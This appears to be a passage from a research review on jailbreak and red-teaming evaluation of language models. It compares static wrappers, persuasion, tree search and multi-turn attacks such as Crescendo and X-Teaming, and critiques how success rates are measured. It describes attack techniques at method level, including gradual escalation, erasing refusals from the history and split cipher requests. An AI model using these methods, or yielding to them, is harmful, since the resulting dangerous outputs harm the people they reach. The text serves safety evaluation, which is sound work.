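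### Old wrappers against newer models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, made a similar comparison on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. The goals were 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The static suite put each request through six fixed wrappers, including encodings, ciphers, split-up requests, a well-known role-play and an encyclopedia framing. In the other attacks, an open-weight model with its refusals removed wrote the prompts. An apparent success flagged by a scoring model counted only if at least four of five judge models from different companies confirmed it.

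| Attack in Franco's study | Sees the target's replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed wrappers | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Tree search writes several candidate prompts, drops the weak ones and expands the promising ones, here to a depth of three. Its ASR on Opus 4.8 is 50 times that of the fixed wrappers, but the wrapper ASR is per attempt (46,956 attempts, six for every goal), while the search ASR is per goal, with each whole search counted once. The wrappers had 80 confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 and 17 on Fable 5, so they succeeded on at most 1.0% and 0.2% of the goals. Measured by goal, tree search's success rate was at least 8 times the wrappers' on Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times theirs on Fable 5.

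Franco concludes that adaptive attacks decisively beat static ones, and that obfuscation alone no longer works against frontier models. The second conclusion is well supported for these six wrappers on these two models. The first needs a qualification because one-shot persuasion gets no feedback and so doesn't adapt to the target either. Yet on Opus 4.8 it had 235 confirmed successes from 7,826 prompts, while the wrappers had 80 from six times as many. In tree search, more than half of the successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, before much feedback could have accumulated. Much of the advantage over templates therefore seems to come from writing a new, plausible framing for each goal. Feedback adds more, especially against Fable 5, where the ASR rises from 0.42% to 5.02%.

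Some of the difference between the targets comes from how often they replied. Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to 56.1% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate on both, 9.7% and 10.1%. The absolute rates are probably too low, because successes that the first scorer missed never reached the judges. However, the tests did not model the filters and monitoring that can protect a deployed product.

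### What ordinary users try

If most real attackers use simple methods, a suite of simple attacks could cover much of the everyday risk while reaching very little of the attack space. Creo and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks are more complex than normal conversation. They sorted conversations into successful jailbreaks, failed jailbreaks and normal chats, and drew a sample of 103,981. They compared each pair of groups on 12 measures, such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far a text can be compressed, for a total of 36 comparisons.

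With samples this large, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so they relied on an effect size called Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

Here $X$ is the score of a random text from one group and $Y$ the score of a random text from the other. A value of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and 1 or −1 means the groups don't overlap. The mean over the 36 comparisons was 0.016, with a standard deviation of 0.085. Only three comparisons exceeded 0.15 in either direction, so the mean isn't close to 0 just because positive and negative values cancel. The largest value was 0.20, for length in words. Ignoring ties, this means a random message from a successful jailbreak is longer than a random normal one about 60% of the time.

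Creo and colleagues infer that human jailbreaks have a practical ceiling on complexity and that defenders need not prepare for an endless escalation, but their data support a weaker claim. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic classifier rated both the user and the assistant as toxic. That definition could include an insulting exchange with no forbidden goal, and it is most likely to miss the multi-turn attacks that matter most here, in which a polite, gradual conversation ends in dangerous instructions. Their complexity measures also describe the text rather than the plan behind it, so a clever sequence of five questions could score as simple if its sentences are short and readable.

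The trend data come from WildChat, whose users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People may have kept their attacks simple because simple attacks worked on those models. Creo and colleagues also acknowledge that experts could develop more sophisticated jailbreaks, which laypeople could then copy without having the skill to write them.

Even so, it makes sense to test simple attacks first. Rawat and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every attack and category of harm, and recommend prioritizing likely or severe attacks. They add that real attackers tend to choose simple methods that need few resources. A corpus of real conversations is a sensible sample for estimating how often ordinary users will succeed, but a poor one for finding the rare strategies of a determined attacker.

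### What fixed attacks are still good for

Fixed attacks are cheap to run. Aracan's tutorial presents garak as a way to test a model immediately on hardware the developer already owns, whereas Franco planned a third, iterative attack on Fable 5.1 and abandoned it because of the cost. A scan with fixed attacks is a worthwhile first check because any failure it finds in the model is real, provided the detector is right. A clean result shows only that these particular texts didn't work, and given the results of Nasr and colleagues, a near-zero ASR on fixed attacks is not good evidence that a defence is robust.

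Fixed attacks also allow a controlled comparison between models, since every model receives the same text. An automated attacker may change between tests. In Franco's study, the original attacker model was out of date by the time Fable 5.1 was ready for testing, so Franco replaced it, and some of the rise in persuasion ASR from 0.42% to 7.63% could be due to the new attacker. A fixed set of prompts avoids this problem, but the comparison covers only the attacks in the set and can't distinguish models that all score zero. garak's *FAQ* says that garak's scores are not scientifically valid and that scores from different probes can't be meaningfully compared.

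The criticism applies least to using saved attacks to catch regressions. Developers can check whether an attack they blocked has started working again by resending it after every update. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the attack is old or that the defence was fitted to it. The check seems worth repeating even for minor releases, because Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 on persuasion while its failures on child-safety goals under tree search fell by almost half. Franco did not run the fixed wrappers on Fable 5.1, so the study can't show whether any of those old attacks worked again.

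Finally, testers know exactly what a fixed suite contains. garak logs every prompt, reply and score, so an auditor can reconstruct a test and work out which pairs of wrapper and goal it tried. An adaptive attacker's prompts can't be listed until it has run, and the next run may produce different ones. Developers can train on a public list, though, and the suite then loses its value as a test of anything new. Keeping some of the attacks private slows this, but outsiders can no longer check what the suite contains.

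## What does testing a single turn leave out?

Most fixed suites send the target one message and judge one reply. In a longer conversation, an attacker can split the objective over several messages so that no single one looks harmful, and a filter that checks messages one at a time may find nothing to block. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024) disguised harmful requests with a word-substitution cipher, divided them into short messages and tested them against NeMo Guardrails, a filter that uses a language model to detect harmful input. When the filter used GPT-3.5, 45.5% of the attacks got through if it checked each message in isolation, and even more, 62.2%, if it checked the whole conversation. When it used GPT-4 and checked the whole conversation, none got through. However, the GPT-4 version also flagged 96.1% of harmless requests in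 the same cipher and missed 51.8% of the attacks when each arrived as a single message, so it was probably reacting to the format rather than piecing the requests together.

A language model also bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own replies. Once it has answered an introductory question, the next request can look like a natural continuation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* using STAR, a role-play framework. They kept the final request fixed and changed the dialogue before it. Shuffling the earlier scenes made the target comply less, even though the content was the same. Inserting a refusal also reduced compliance, most when it came late or replaced the opening scene.

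They also measured the strength of the "refusal direction", a pattern of internal activity that earlier research had linked to refusing, in Llama 3 8B. At the last layer, it was 2.35 for the bare request, 0.13 after one turn of STAR and about −0.01 by the third. Nearly all of the drop came in the first turn, when STAR sets up the role and softens the request, which suggests that a good opening message mattered more than gradual weakening over later turns.

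An attacker can also learn from refusals. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that successful five-turn attacks usually start with safe messages and become more harmful later. Failed ones often turn harmful too early or stay harmless to the end. The right pace depends on the target, so the attacker has to find it by trial. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but those on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rarely did. A refusal gives the attacker information, but it also stays in the conversation and makes further refusals more likely, so the attacker will sometimes do better to start again.

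### Why more one-turn prompts don't help

Let $h$ be the conversation so far and $x$ the attacker's next message. The chance that the target fails is

$$P(\text{failure} \mid h, x)$$

and a one-turn suite measures it only for an empty $h$. Suppose a request succeeds once in 10,000 tries when it opens a conversation, but half the time after a particular four-turn exchange. Another million opening messages would give a more precise estimate of the first number and no information about the second.

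As counted earlier, ten strategies give 111,110 possible sequences of one to five turns. A one-turn suite can cover at most 10 of them, however many wordings and goals it includes.

However, a single long message can imitate a conversation. *M2S* (2025) uses simple formatting rules to convert human red-teamers' successful multi-turn attacks into single prompts, and reports that the prompts are as potent as the original conversations. If so, some attacks that people found through conversation also work in a single turn. But the method needs a successful conversation to convert, so it doesn't show that a single-turn search would have found the same attacks.

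### Three explanations for one gap

Multi-turn attacks often have much higher success rates than single-turn ones, but that alone does not show that history matters. *AutoAdv* (2025), which describes an automated attacker, reports 86% success over five turns and 35% in one, and suggests that extended conversations wear down the target's defences. Yet if an attacker simply made $n$ independent attempts, each with success probability $p$, its chance of succeeding at least once would be

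$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

For $p = 0.35$ and $n = 5$ this is 88%. Five independent attempts could therefore explain the whole gap, without any effect of history. Attempts at the same goal are rarely independent, since a goal that fails once is more likely to fail again, so the true figure for five fresh attempts would probably be lower. Still, the comparison can't separate the effect of history from the effect of extra attempts.

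A third possibility is that the multi-turn prompts come from a better writer. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that when researchers compare complete attack methods, one may do better because of its prompt generation, its control policy or a larger search budget.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same attacker the same goals and, say, five messages per goal, with the same judge throughout. It would run the attacker in three ways:

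- **No memory:** every message opens a new conversation, and the attacker sees none of the earlier replies.
- **Attacker memory only:** every message opens a new conversation, but the attacker reads all the earlier replies before writing the next message.
- **Full history:** all five messages go into one conversation, which both sides can read.

The gain from one attempt to five without memory is the effect of extra attempts. The further gain from adding attacker memory is the effect of learning from replies. Any further gain from full history reflects dependence on history, and a different prompt generator can't explain it because all three comparisons use the same attacker.

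The attacker has to be told which version it is in, since a request like "now expand the second point" is useless in a new conversation. The judge should read all five replies together each time, because a harmful answer can be spread over several replies that look harmless separately.

### How close the published comparisons come

The closest evidence is an ablation of STAR by Li and colleagues. When they removed the dialogue history, so that the attack became a series of one-turn queries, the failure rate on Llama 3 8B dropped by 25.5%, the largest effect of removing any component. If the figure is in percentage points, as it appears to be, the rate fell from 94% to about 68%, so most of the failures didn't depend on the history.

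The ablation may overstate the effect of history in an ordinary chat. STAR writes its next message from the stored history, so removing that history may have taken away the attacker's feedback as well as the target's context. STAR also replaces refusals in the history with harmless text, which an attacker can do only if it controls the record that the target reads.

*FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Meta that generates opening messages, learns from a log of which ones worked, and extends each into a conversation that can include images. With the same attacker and judge, its attack success rate against Llama Maverick was 13.7% with one turn and 21.7% with three.

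The budgets were unequal, though, because a three-turn attack sends three messages. Three independent one-turn attempts, each with a 13.7% chance of success, would succeed at least once 35.7% of the time, which is above the 21.7% that FERRET achieved. If the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the rate would stay at 13.7%. FERRET's result lies between these two rates, so the conversation history may have raised the success rate, had no effect, or even lowered it. Running the one-turn version three times per attack would have been a much better control.

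*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same harmful intents in one turn and over two to six turns. Its benchmark has 10,389 multi-turn attacks on 2,665 intents. It reports that the gap in attack success rate between single-turn and multi-turn attacks grows with the number of turns. In the five categories where one-turn prompts did worst, six-turn attacks raised the success rate by up to 44.8%.

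The comparison uses the same intents but different prompt generators. A separate system, ADV-LLM, wrote the one-turn prompts, while the multi-turn ones came from attackers that Song and colleagues fine-tuned over several rounds. Their pipeline also kept a multi-turn attack only if it succeeded in at least 75% of its tests on a set of open models. Picking the categories with the lowest one-turn scores probably exaggerates the gain further, since some of those scores will be low by chance. But the attacks are scripted in advance, so a live attacker, who could learn from refusals during the conversation, might do better.

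A smaller test in the same paper uses 50 new intents from another dataset. It compares the dataset's original one-turn prompts with conversations that the fine-tuned attackers wrote for the same intents.

| Target in *MultiBreak* | One turn | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

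The gains are much smaller here, and going beyond six turns adds little to ASR on two targets and lowers it on the third. With only 50 intents, a one-turn ASR of 8% is four successes. The generator still differs too, because nobody had optimized the original prompts as attacks on these targets.

A comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks needs the same judge for both, because judges' scores can differ widely. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the full MultiBreak benchmark had an attack success rate of 83.3% with LLaMA Guard as the judge and 26.6% with GPT-4o-mini. Changing judges between the two conditions could therefore produce a large gap even if the number of turns had no effect.

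Gibbs and colleagues had already removed the generator problem in 2024 by changing only the structure of the prompt. They sent eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta the same text, either as one message or in pieces, and labelled the results by hand. The final piece contains the actual instruction, so the multi-turn version gets little benefit from extra attempts. Across 382 cases, the attack success rate was 21.0% in one turn and 24.1% in several.

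That small average hides larger differences between models. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only in pieces and 8.3% worked only as one message. On GPT-3.5, 33.3% worked only as one message and none worked only in pieces. This may be partly because GPT-3.5 often failed to follow the cipher and understood just 16.7% of the split-up versions. Among attacks that the models understood, the average ASR was 28.7% in one turn and 36.1% in several.

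These asymmetries may partly reflect chance, because Gibbs and colleagues ran each prompt only once. If format made no difference and every prompt had a two-in-three chance of success either way, half of the successful attacks would still work in only one format. The direction of the difference is better evidence that format matters, but the samples are small. The Opus percentages are consistent with as few as 12 successful attacks, of which five worked only in pieces and one worked only whole. If format made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time.

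The study shows that testers can't assume the two formats are interchangeable, but it can't show how much an adaptive conversation adds, because the pieces stay the same whatever the target replies.

### When one message is enough

The strongest counter-evidence comes from an attacker that could use several turns but gained little from them. In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained a small model called Slingshot to talk a larger agent into using its tools in ways it would normally refuse. Slingshot could only talk to the agent, which could, for example, read private data or send messages. A program checked whether the forbidden action had taken place, so success didn't depend on a judge's opinion of the text.

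Nellessen and Kachman trained one version of their attacker for a single turn and another for up to three. On the 41 hardest tasks, success rates peaked during training at 73.1% for the single-turn version and 77.4% for the other, a gap equivalent to fewer than two tasks. The researchers had expected elaborate social engineering, but both versions settled on short, direct messages of about 70 tokens (word-pieces) that resembled system instructions. The single-turn version had a larger token budget but didn't use it.

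Slingshot, the single-turn attacker, also worked on some models it had not trained against, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 56.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 57.8% on DeepSeek V3.1. Nellessen and Kachman conclude that multi-turn persuasion is unnecessary in their setting. This is convincing for the models on which Slingshot succeeded. But its ASR was 1.0% on Llama 4 Maverick, 0.3% on GPT-5 Nano and 0.0% on Claude 3 Haiku, and the results don't show whether a longer conversation would have worked on those models.

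The reward may also have discouraged longer attacks. It was halved if the transcript contained a refusal, so an attacker that learned from a refusal and then succeeded would earn less than one that succeeded at once. Once a short message works most of the time, training also puts little pressure on the attacker to find a three-turn alternative. The experiment shows that one message can be enough, but it does not rule out multi-turn weaknesses.

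The answer also varies by target in *Not All Turns Matter*. Averaged over three targets, the single-turn methods it tested had ASRs of 20% to 41%, and the multi-turn methods that rely on prompting had 22% to 38%. But on gpt-oss-20b, the single-turn methods had ASRs of 2% to 5%, while the multi-turn method ActorAttack reached 27% to 41%, depending on the benchmark. Crescendo, also multi-turn, reached only 7% to 11%, so using several turns doesn't by itself produce a high ASR. The methods use different attacker models, which makes this weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

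Successful multi-turn attacks often contain turns they don't need. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) replayed only the last few messages of successful attacks in a new conversation, with the target writing new replies. They define the effective horizon as the smallest number of final messages that recovers the original score, within a small tolerance. For two-turn attacks, the horizon averaged 73% of the original length with X-Teaming, a prompted attacker, and 68% with TROJail, a trained one. The horizon of a two-turn attack can only be 50% or 100% of its length, so about 54% of the X-Teaming attacks and 64% of the TROJail attacks needed only the last message.

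Longer attacks usually needed more than one message. Across 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, an average of 51% of the messages were needed, or about 2.6 per attack. This is probably an underestimate, because the procedure replays each attack at several lengths and records the shortest that works, so a lucky reply can make an attack seem to need fewer messages than it does. Repeating each replay would reduce the bias.

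He and colleagues reached a similar figure by deleting one earlier turn at a time and asking the target for a new final reply. Deleting the turn made the attack fail in 47.1% of cases and made no difference in the other 52.9%. Some of the turns that seemed necessary may not have been, because a target whose replies vary randomly could refuse the second time even with the full history. Regenerating the final reply without deleting anything would show how often that happens.

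An attacker may need a turn to discover an attack even if the turn isn't needed to carry it out. For example, the reply to an earlier message might show the attacker what to ask last, and the attack might then work without that message. Wei and colleagues make this distinction. A tester can often shorten a known attack for replay, sometimes to a single message, but may still need the longer conversation to find it.

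Keeping the full conversation history can also make an attack less likely to succeed. Wei and colleagues gave failed five-turn attacks up to five more turns, continuing either from the full conversation or from a shortened version of its most promising point. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, X-Teaming had succeeded on 13.8% of goals after the first five turns. Continuing from the full conversation raised this to 22.0%, and using the shortened version raised it to 33.9%. Finding the shortened version takes extra queries, so the query budgets weren't equal here either.

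## How far does a prompted attacker get without training?

A prompted attacker works from written instructions. Its weights never change, so anything it learns has to go into its prompt as text.

In most of these systems, a judge scores each reply from the target, and rules determine whether to continue, rewrite the message, start again or stop. The designs differ mainly in where the attack strategy comes from.

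### One strategy, many plans, or a memory

Crescendo uses a single strategy, gradual escalation. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) gave the attacker, GPT-4, a long prompt explaining the strategy, with examples of it working. The conversation opens on a harmless related topic, and each later message asks for a little more, building on what the target has just written. If the target refuses, the program deletes that exchange from the target's history but keeps a note of it for the attacker, which then rephrases. The program can backtrack this way up to ten times. The deletion prevents a refusal from making further refusals more likely, but it only works where the user can edit or resend earlier messages.

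An attack seems more likely to succeed when it builds on the target's own words. Russinovich and colleagues tried to get Llama 2 70B to use a swear word. They estimated that the last message had a 99.9% chance of success when it referred back to the earlier conversation, but less than 1% when it named the word more directly. These estimates are rough because they measure the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure", and they come from one example.

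*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the single strategy with a pool of strategies. For each goal, a planner model writes up to 50 plans, each with a persona, a setting, an approach and an outline of the turns. An attacker model carries out one plan at a time, and a verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score drops, an optimizer rewrites the message. Without the optimizer, the attack achieved 70.7% of its goals with 10 plans and 97.6% with 40, against a version of Llama 3 8B with extra safety training. It also reached 97.6% with 10 plans and up to two rewrites of a failing message, so rewriting helped as much as 30 extra plans. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 goals, in which case a difference of a few points is only one or two goals.

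*Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes GALA, an attacker that keeps notes between attempts. It starts with six tactics from a taxonomy of human jailbreaks and can combine or switch them at every turn. After a success, it looks for a new tactic to add and updates its notes on which tactics suit which goals. After a failure, it writes advice on how to word the next attempt at the same goal. Against Llama 3.1 8B, GALA succeeded on 80% of 100 goals without learning from successes or failures, and on 87% when it learned from both. Its diversity score, an average embedding distance, only rose from 0.22 to 0.24.

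GALA's new tactics also look fairly close to the old ones. In one that Chen and colleagues present as entirely new, the attacker asks the target to drop its disclaimers and use blunter language. But in another of their examples, GALA uses one of the original six tactics to try to remove disclaimers.

*PLAGUE* (Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar, 2025) describes an attacker that stores successful plans and retrieves up to two from similar goals before planning a new attack. Its library starts with two strategies adapted from Crescendo. On OpenAI's o3, with six messages per attempt and the better of two attempts counted, retrieval raised the success rate from 58.2% to 66.2%. Feedback from a scoring model raised the rate more, from 47.0% to 59.0%. On Claude Opus 4.1, retrieval added less than one point, bringing the rate to 31.8%. The rate was 46.7% when Crescendo wrote the closing messages instead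 of GOAT, another prompted attacker.

### What the instructions make likely

In principle, all four systems can produce almost any text trajectory, because a language model gives nearly every message some probability. The instructions change which messages are likely, and an attacker with a limited number of attempts is unlikely to produce the rare ones. If an attacker has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying a certain line of attack on each attempt, 15 attempts will include it about 0.15% of the time.

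Crescendo escalates at every turn, so it uses only one of the 100,000 five-turn strategy plans in the earlier example, although its wording depends on the replies. X-Teaming varies the persona and setting widely, but its planner is supposed to move from neutral topics towards the goal. Many of its plans may therefore be gradual escalation with different characters.

GALA's six tactics allow $6^5$ = 7,776 five-turn sequences, even with only one tactic per message, and a seventh tactic raises this to $7^5$ = 16,807. But GALA makes at most two attempts at each of 100 goals, so it tries no more than 200 of these sequences. PLAGUE's memory steers new attacks towards plans that have already worked, which probably raises its success rate more than its coverage.

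Prompted attackers seem to stay close to their instructions. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a system prompt that named some persuasive strategies, then let them hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets. The researchers sorted the strategies the attackers used into ten categories. Most matched the ones in the prompt, and the attackers showed "little additional creativity".

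### Five attacks under the same rules

Papers that introduce an attack usually report that it beats earlier ones. For example, Rahman and colleagues report a success rate on GPT-4o of 94.3% for X-Teaming and 46.0% for Crescendo. In MT-JailBench, a benchmark from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues found that Crescendo did better than X-Teaming when both attacks had the same small budget and had to satisfy the same judges.

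MT-JailBench splits every attack into five modules, so that testers can change one and keep the others fixed:

- The evaluation function judges each reply.
- The attack strategy sets the general plan.
- Prompt generation writes the messages, either all in advance or one at a time in response to the target.
- Prompt refinement rewrites a message that failed.
- Flow control chooses whether to continue, retry, restart or stop.

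Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo, X-Teaming and three other attacks this way. Chain of Attack (CoA) drafts a chain of messages and checks whether the replies are getting closer in meaning to the goal. Foot-in-the-Door (FITD) drafts a series of increasingly harmful requests. ActorBreaker builds its conversations around "actors" connected with the goal. The attacker model was always Qwen2.5-32B, and the goals were 159 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test set.

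In the generous setting, each attack kept roughly its original configuration and could make up to 50 exchanges with the target. In the tight setting, each attack had 10 exchanges, one strategy, no restarts and at most three retries per turn. Conversations were limited to five turns in both settings. Zhang and colleagues first scored each attack with its default judge, then counted only the successes on which three judges agreed.

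| Attack in *MT-JailBench* | GPT-4o, 50 exchanges, default judge | GPT-4o, 10 exchanges, default judge | GPT-4o, 50 exchanges, all judges | GPT-4o, 10 exchanges, all judges | GPT-5, 10 exchanges, all judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% | 25.2% |
| CoA | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% | 10.7% |
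| FITD | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 7.6% |

The choice of judge affected FITD's success rate more than that of the other attacks. In the generous setting, FITD's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% on the same conversations when all three judges had to agree. FITD's default judge comes from the paper that introduced the attack. When Zhang and colleagues applied one judge at a time, FITD's success rate under CoA's judge was less than half its rate under the default judge. They suggest that a judge designed for one attack may overfit to it.

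The 17.6% probably understates what FITD could do with a stricter judge. An attack normally stops when its judge reports success, so a lenient judge can end the conversation at a half-harmful reply that further messages might have made more harmful. The three judges may also be wrong when they agree, because all three are prompts for the same model, GPT-4o, and may share mistakes. Requiring all three to agree will also reject some real successes.

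The smaller budget hurt ActorBreaker most, cutting its success rate by more than half because it could no longer switch to a new actor after a failure. Crescendo's rate didn't fall, but the larger budget had given it only more retries and no new runs, whereas it had ten independent runs per goal in the original paper. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much Crescendo would gain from restarting.

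Even with the same judges, the more successful attack on GPT-4o depends on the number of exchanges allowed. X-Teaming leads by 72.6% to 64.8% with 50 exchanges, but Crescendo leads by 67.3% to 59.8% with 10. On GPT-5, X-Teaming leads by 37.7% to 19.0% with 50 exchanges and by 25.2% to 18.3% with 10. A comparison at one limit can therefore be fair without showing which attack is better at other limits. Plotting success against the number of exchanges would be more informative.

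The smaller gaps may also be partly noise. Under its default judge, Crescendo did 5 points better on GPT-4o with the smaller budget than with the larger one, a difference of eight goals that is probably random variation. Crescendo's lead over X-Teaming in the tight setting is 12 goals, and X-Teaming's lead on GPT-5 is 11.

Zhang and colleagues then started from Crescendo and replaced one module at a time. Changing the prompt generator made the most difference, and Crescendo's own generator worked best. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after seeing the previous reply, while the three weaker attacks draft theirs in advance. This fits the idea that reacting to the target helps, although the generators also differ in other ways.

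Combining parts of existing attacks can make a prompted attacker considerably stronger without any training. CrescendoX, which combines Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control, outperformed both on 19 of 21 targets. It reached 84.3% on GPT-4o and 38.7% on GPT-5, with up to 20 exchanges and a single judge. Plain Crescendo did best on the other two targets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (30.8%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (21.4%).

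### Does a pool of strategies widen the search?

Crescendo uses a predefined strategy, so comparing it with a pool of strategies partly tests Guo and colleagues' claim that predefined templates leave most multi-turn attacks unexplored.

Zhang and colleagues ran the Crescendo and X-Teaming generators 15 times each, with the same refinement and flow control. Crescendo used the same instructions in every run, with a high randomness setting to vary the results, while X-Teaming used a new strategy each time. Each generator's later runs skipped the goals it had already achieved. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs. X-Teaming's rate rose more slowly but ended at a similar level.

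On GPT-4o, X-Teaming's opening messages were slightly more varied than Crescendo's, but the difference nearly disappeared when averaged over all turns. The average similarity between opening messages from different runs was 0.77 for X-Teaming and 0.81 for Crescendo. Over all turns, it was 0.81 and 0.82. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the conversations converge as they approach the same harmful goal. These are embedding similarities, so they reflect the shared topic as well as the strategy.

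The result counts against the idea that a predefined strategy limits how many goals the attacker can achieve. One written strategy can produce many different conversations, and with enough random samples it did as well as a list of 15 strategies. This doesn't show that the two approaches explored the same amount of the attack space, or that either explored much of it, although Zhang and colleagues write that a fixed strategy with random sampling "can still cover the attack space effectively".

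That conclusion is too strong for an experiment that counts achieved goals. Each goal drops out after its first success, so the experiment doesn't test whether a second, different weakness would have worked on it. Two attackers with similar totals may also have achieved different goals. If each achieves 80 of 100, they could have as few as 60 in common.

One way to find out is to train the target to resist one attack and then try the other. Rahman and colleagues did something similar with X-Teaming and ActorAttack, an earlier version of ActorBreaker. Training Qwen2.5-7B on safety data from ActorAttack's developers cut ActorAttack's success rate from 21.4% to 8.8%, but X-Teaming's rate fell only from 79.2% to 77.4%. Training it on data from X-Teaming instead cut X-Teaming's rate to 40.9% and ActorAttack's only to 18.2%.

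This suggests that the two attacks exploit partly different weaknesses, even though both use several turns and generated plans. But X-Teaming tries several plans per goal, so its success rate could stay high even if each plan became less likely to work. Repeating the test with Crescendo and X-Teaming, and comparing success per attempt, would be much better evidence of whether a pool of strategies finds anything a fixed strategy misses.

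### Holding the budget, judge and attacker fixed

How testers count attempts can change a result as much as the attack does. Russinovich and colleagues ran Crescendo ten times on each of 50 tasks. On GPT-4, its average success rate was 56.2%, but it succeeded at least once on 98% of the tasks. Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall rate of 97.14%, which counts the goals (68 of 70) on which at least one pairing of four attackers and nine targets got the maximum harm score. Against Claude 4 Sonnet alone, the four attackers together got that score on only two goals, or 2.86%.

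Chouldechova and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a paper compared an 89% success rate for one jailbreak method with 31% for another. The first figure came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second from a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of the 392 would be harmful 98% of the time.

In their own experiment, they tested repetition alone by sending each of 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a high randomness setting and without a jailbreak. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% with about 50 tries, although the judges weren't identical and some of the requests weren't really harmful. A prompted attacker with ten exchanges should therefore have to beat ten separate tries at the plain request.

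Using the same judge for both attacks is necessary but not enough, because the judge may make more mistakes on one of them. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected measured rate for single attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose two attacks both truly succeed 30% of the time and the judge recognizes 90% of the real successes for each. If it wrongly accepts 5% of the first attack's failures and 30% of the second's, their measured rates will be 30.5% and 48%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each attack and each target.

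The success of a prompted attack also depends on the attacker model. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four prompted attacks, including Crescendo. Models with higher scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, were better attackers. Success fell sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. Some early Llama models resisted better than their scores predicted, so safety training also affects success.

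The choice of attacker model had similarly large effects in other experiments. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, attackers given the same instructions had success rates across all nine targets ranging from 12.86% for Qwen3 235B to 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics or stopped acting as the attacker. GALA's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87% to 51% when Chen and colleagues replaced its attacker, Qwen2.5-72B, with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

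MT-JailBench used the same mid-sized attacker model for every attack, which makes its comparison between attacks fairer but its absolute figures hard to interpret. A stronger model with the same instructions would probably have achieved more than 25.2% on GPT-5. A comparison between a prompted attacker and a trained one should likewise start from the same base model, because otherwise an advantage of the model could be mistaken for an advantage of the method.

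## How does a trained attacker learn to plan a conversation?

Reinforcement learning stores what an attacker discovers in its weights, not in its prompt. The training loop in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) is typical. In each round, the current attacker writes $K$ attacks for each of $G$ goals, the target responds to all $G \times K$ attacks, and a scorer grades the responses. Training then updates the attacker's weights to make higher-scoring attacks more likely, and the next round uses the updated attacker. For a multi-turn attacker, each attack is a whole conversation.

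The score arrives for the conversation, not for the message that made the difference. Many recent methods deal with this through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several conversations about the same goal. If conversation $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group. The update raises the probability of everything the attacker wrote in conversations with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest. A cap on the size of each update stops one lucky group from changing the attacker too much.

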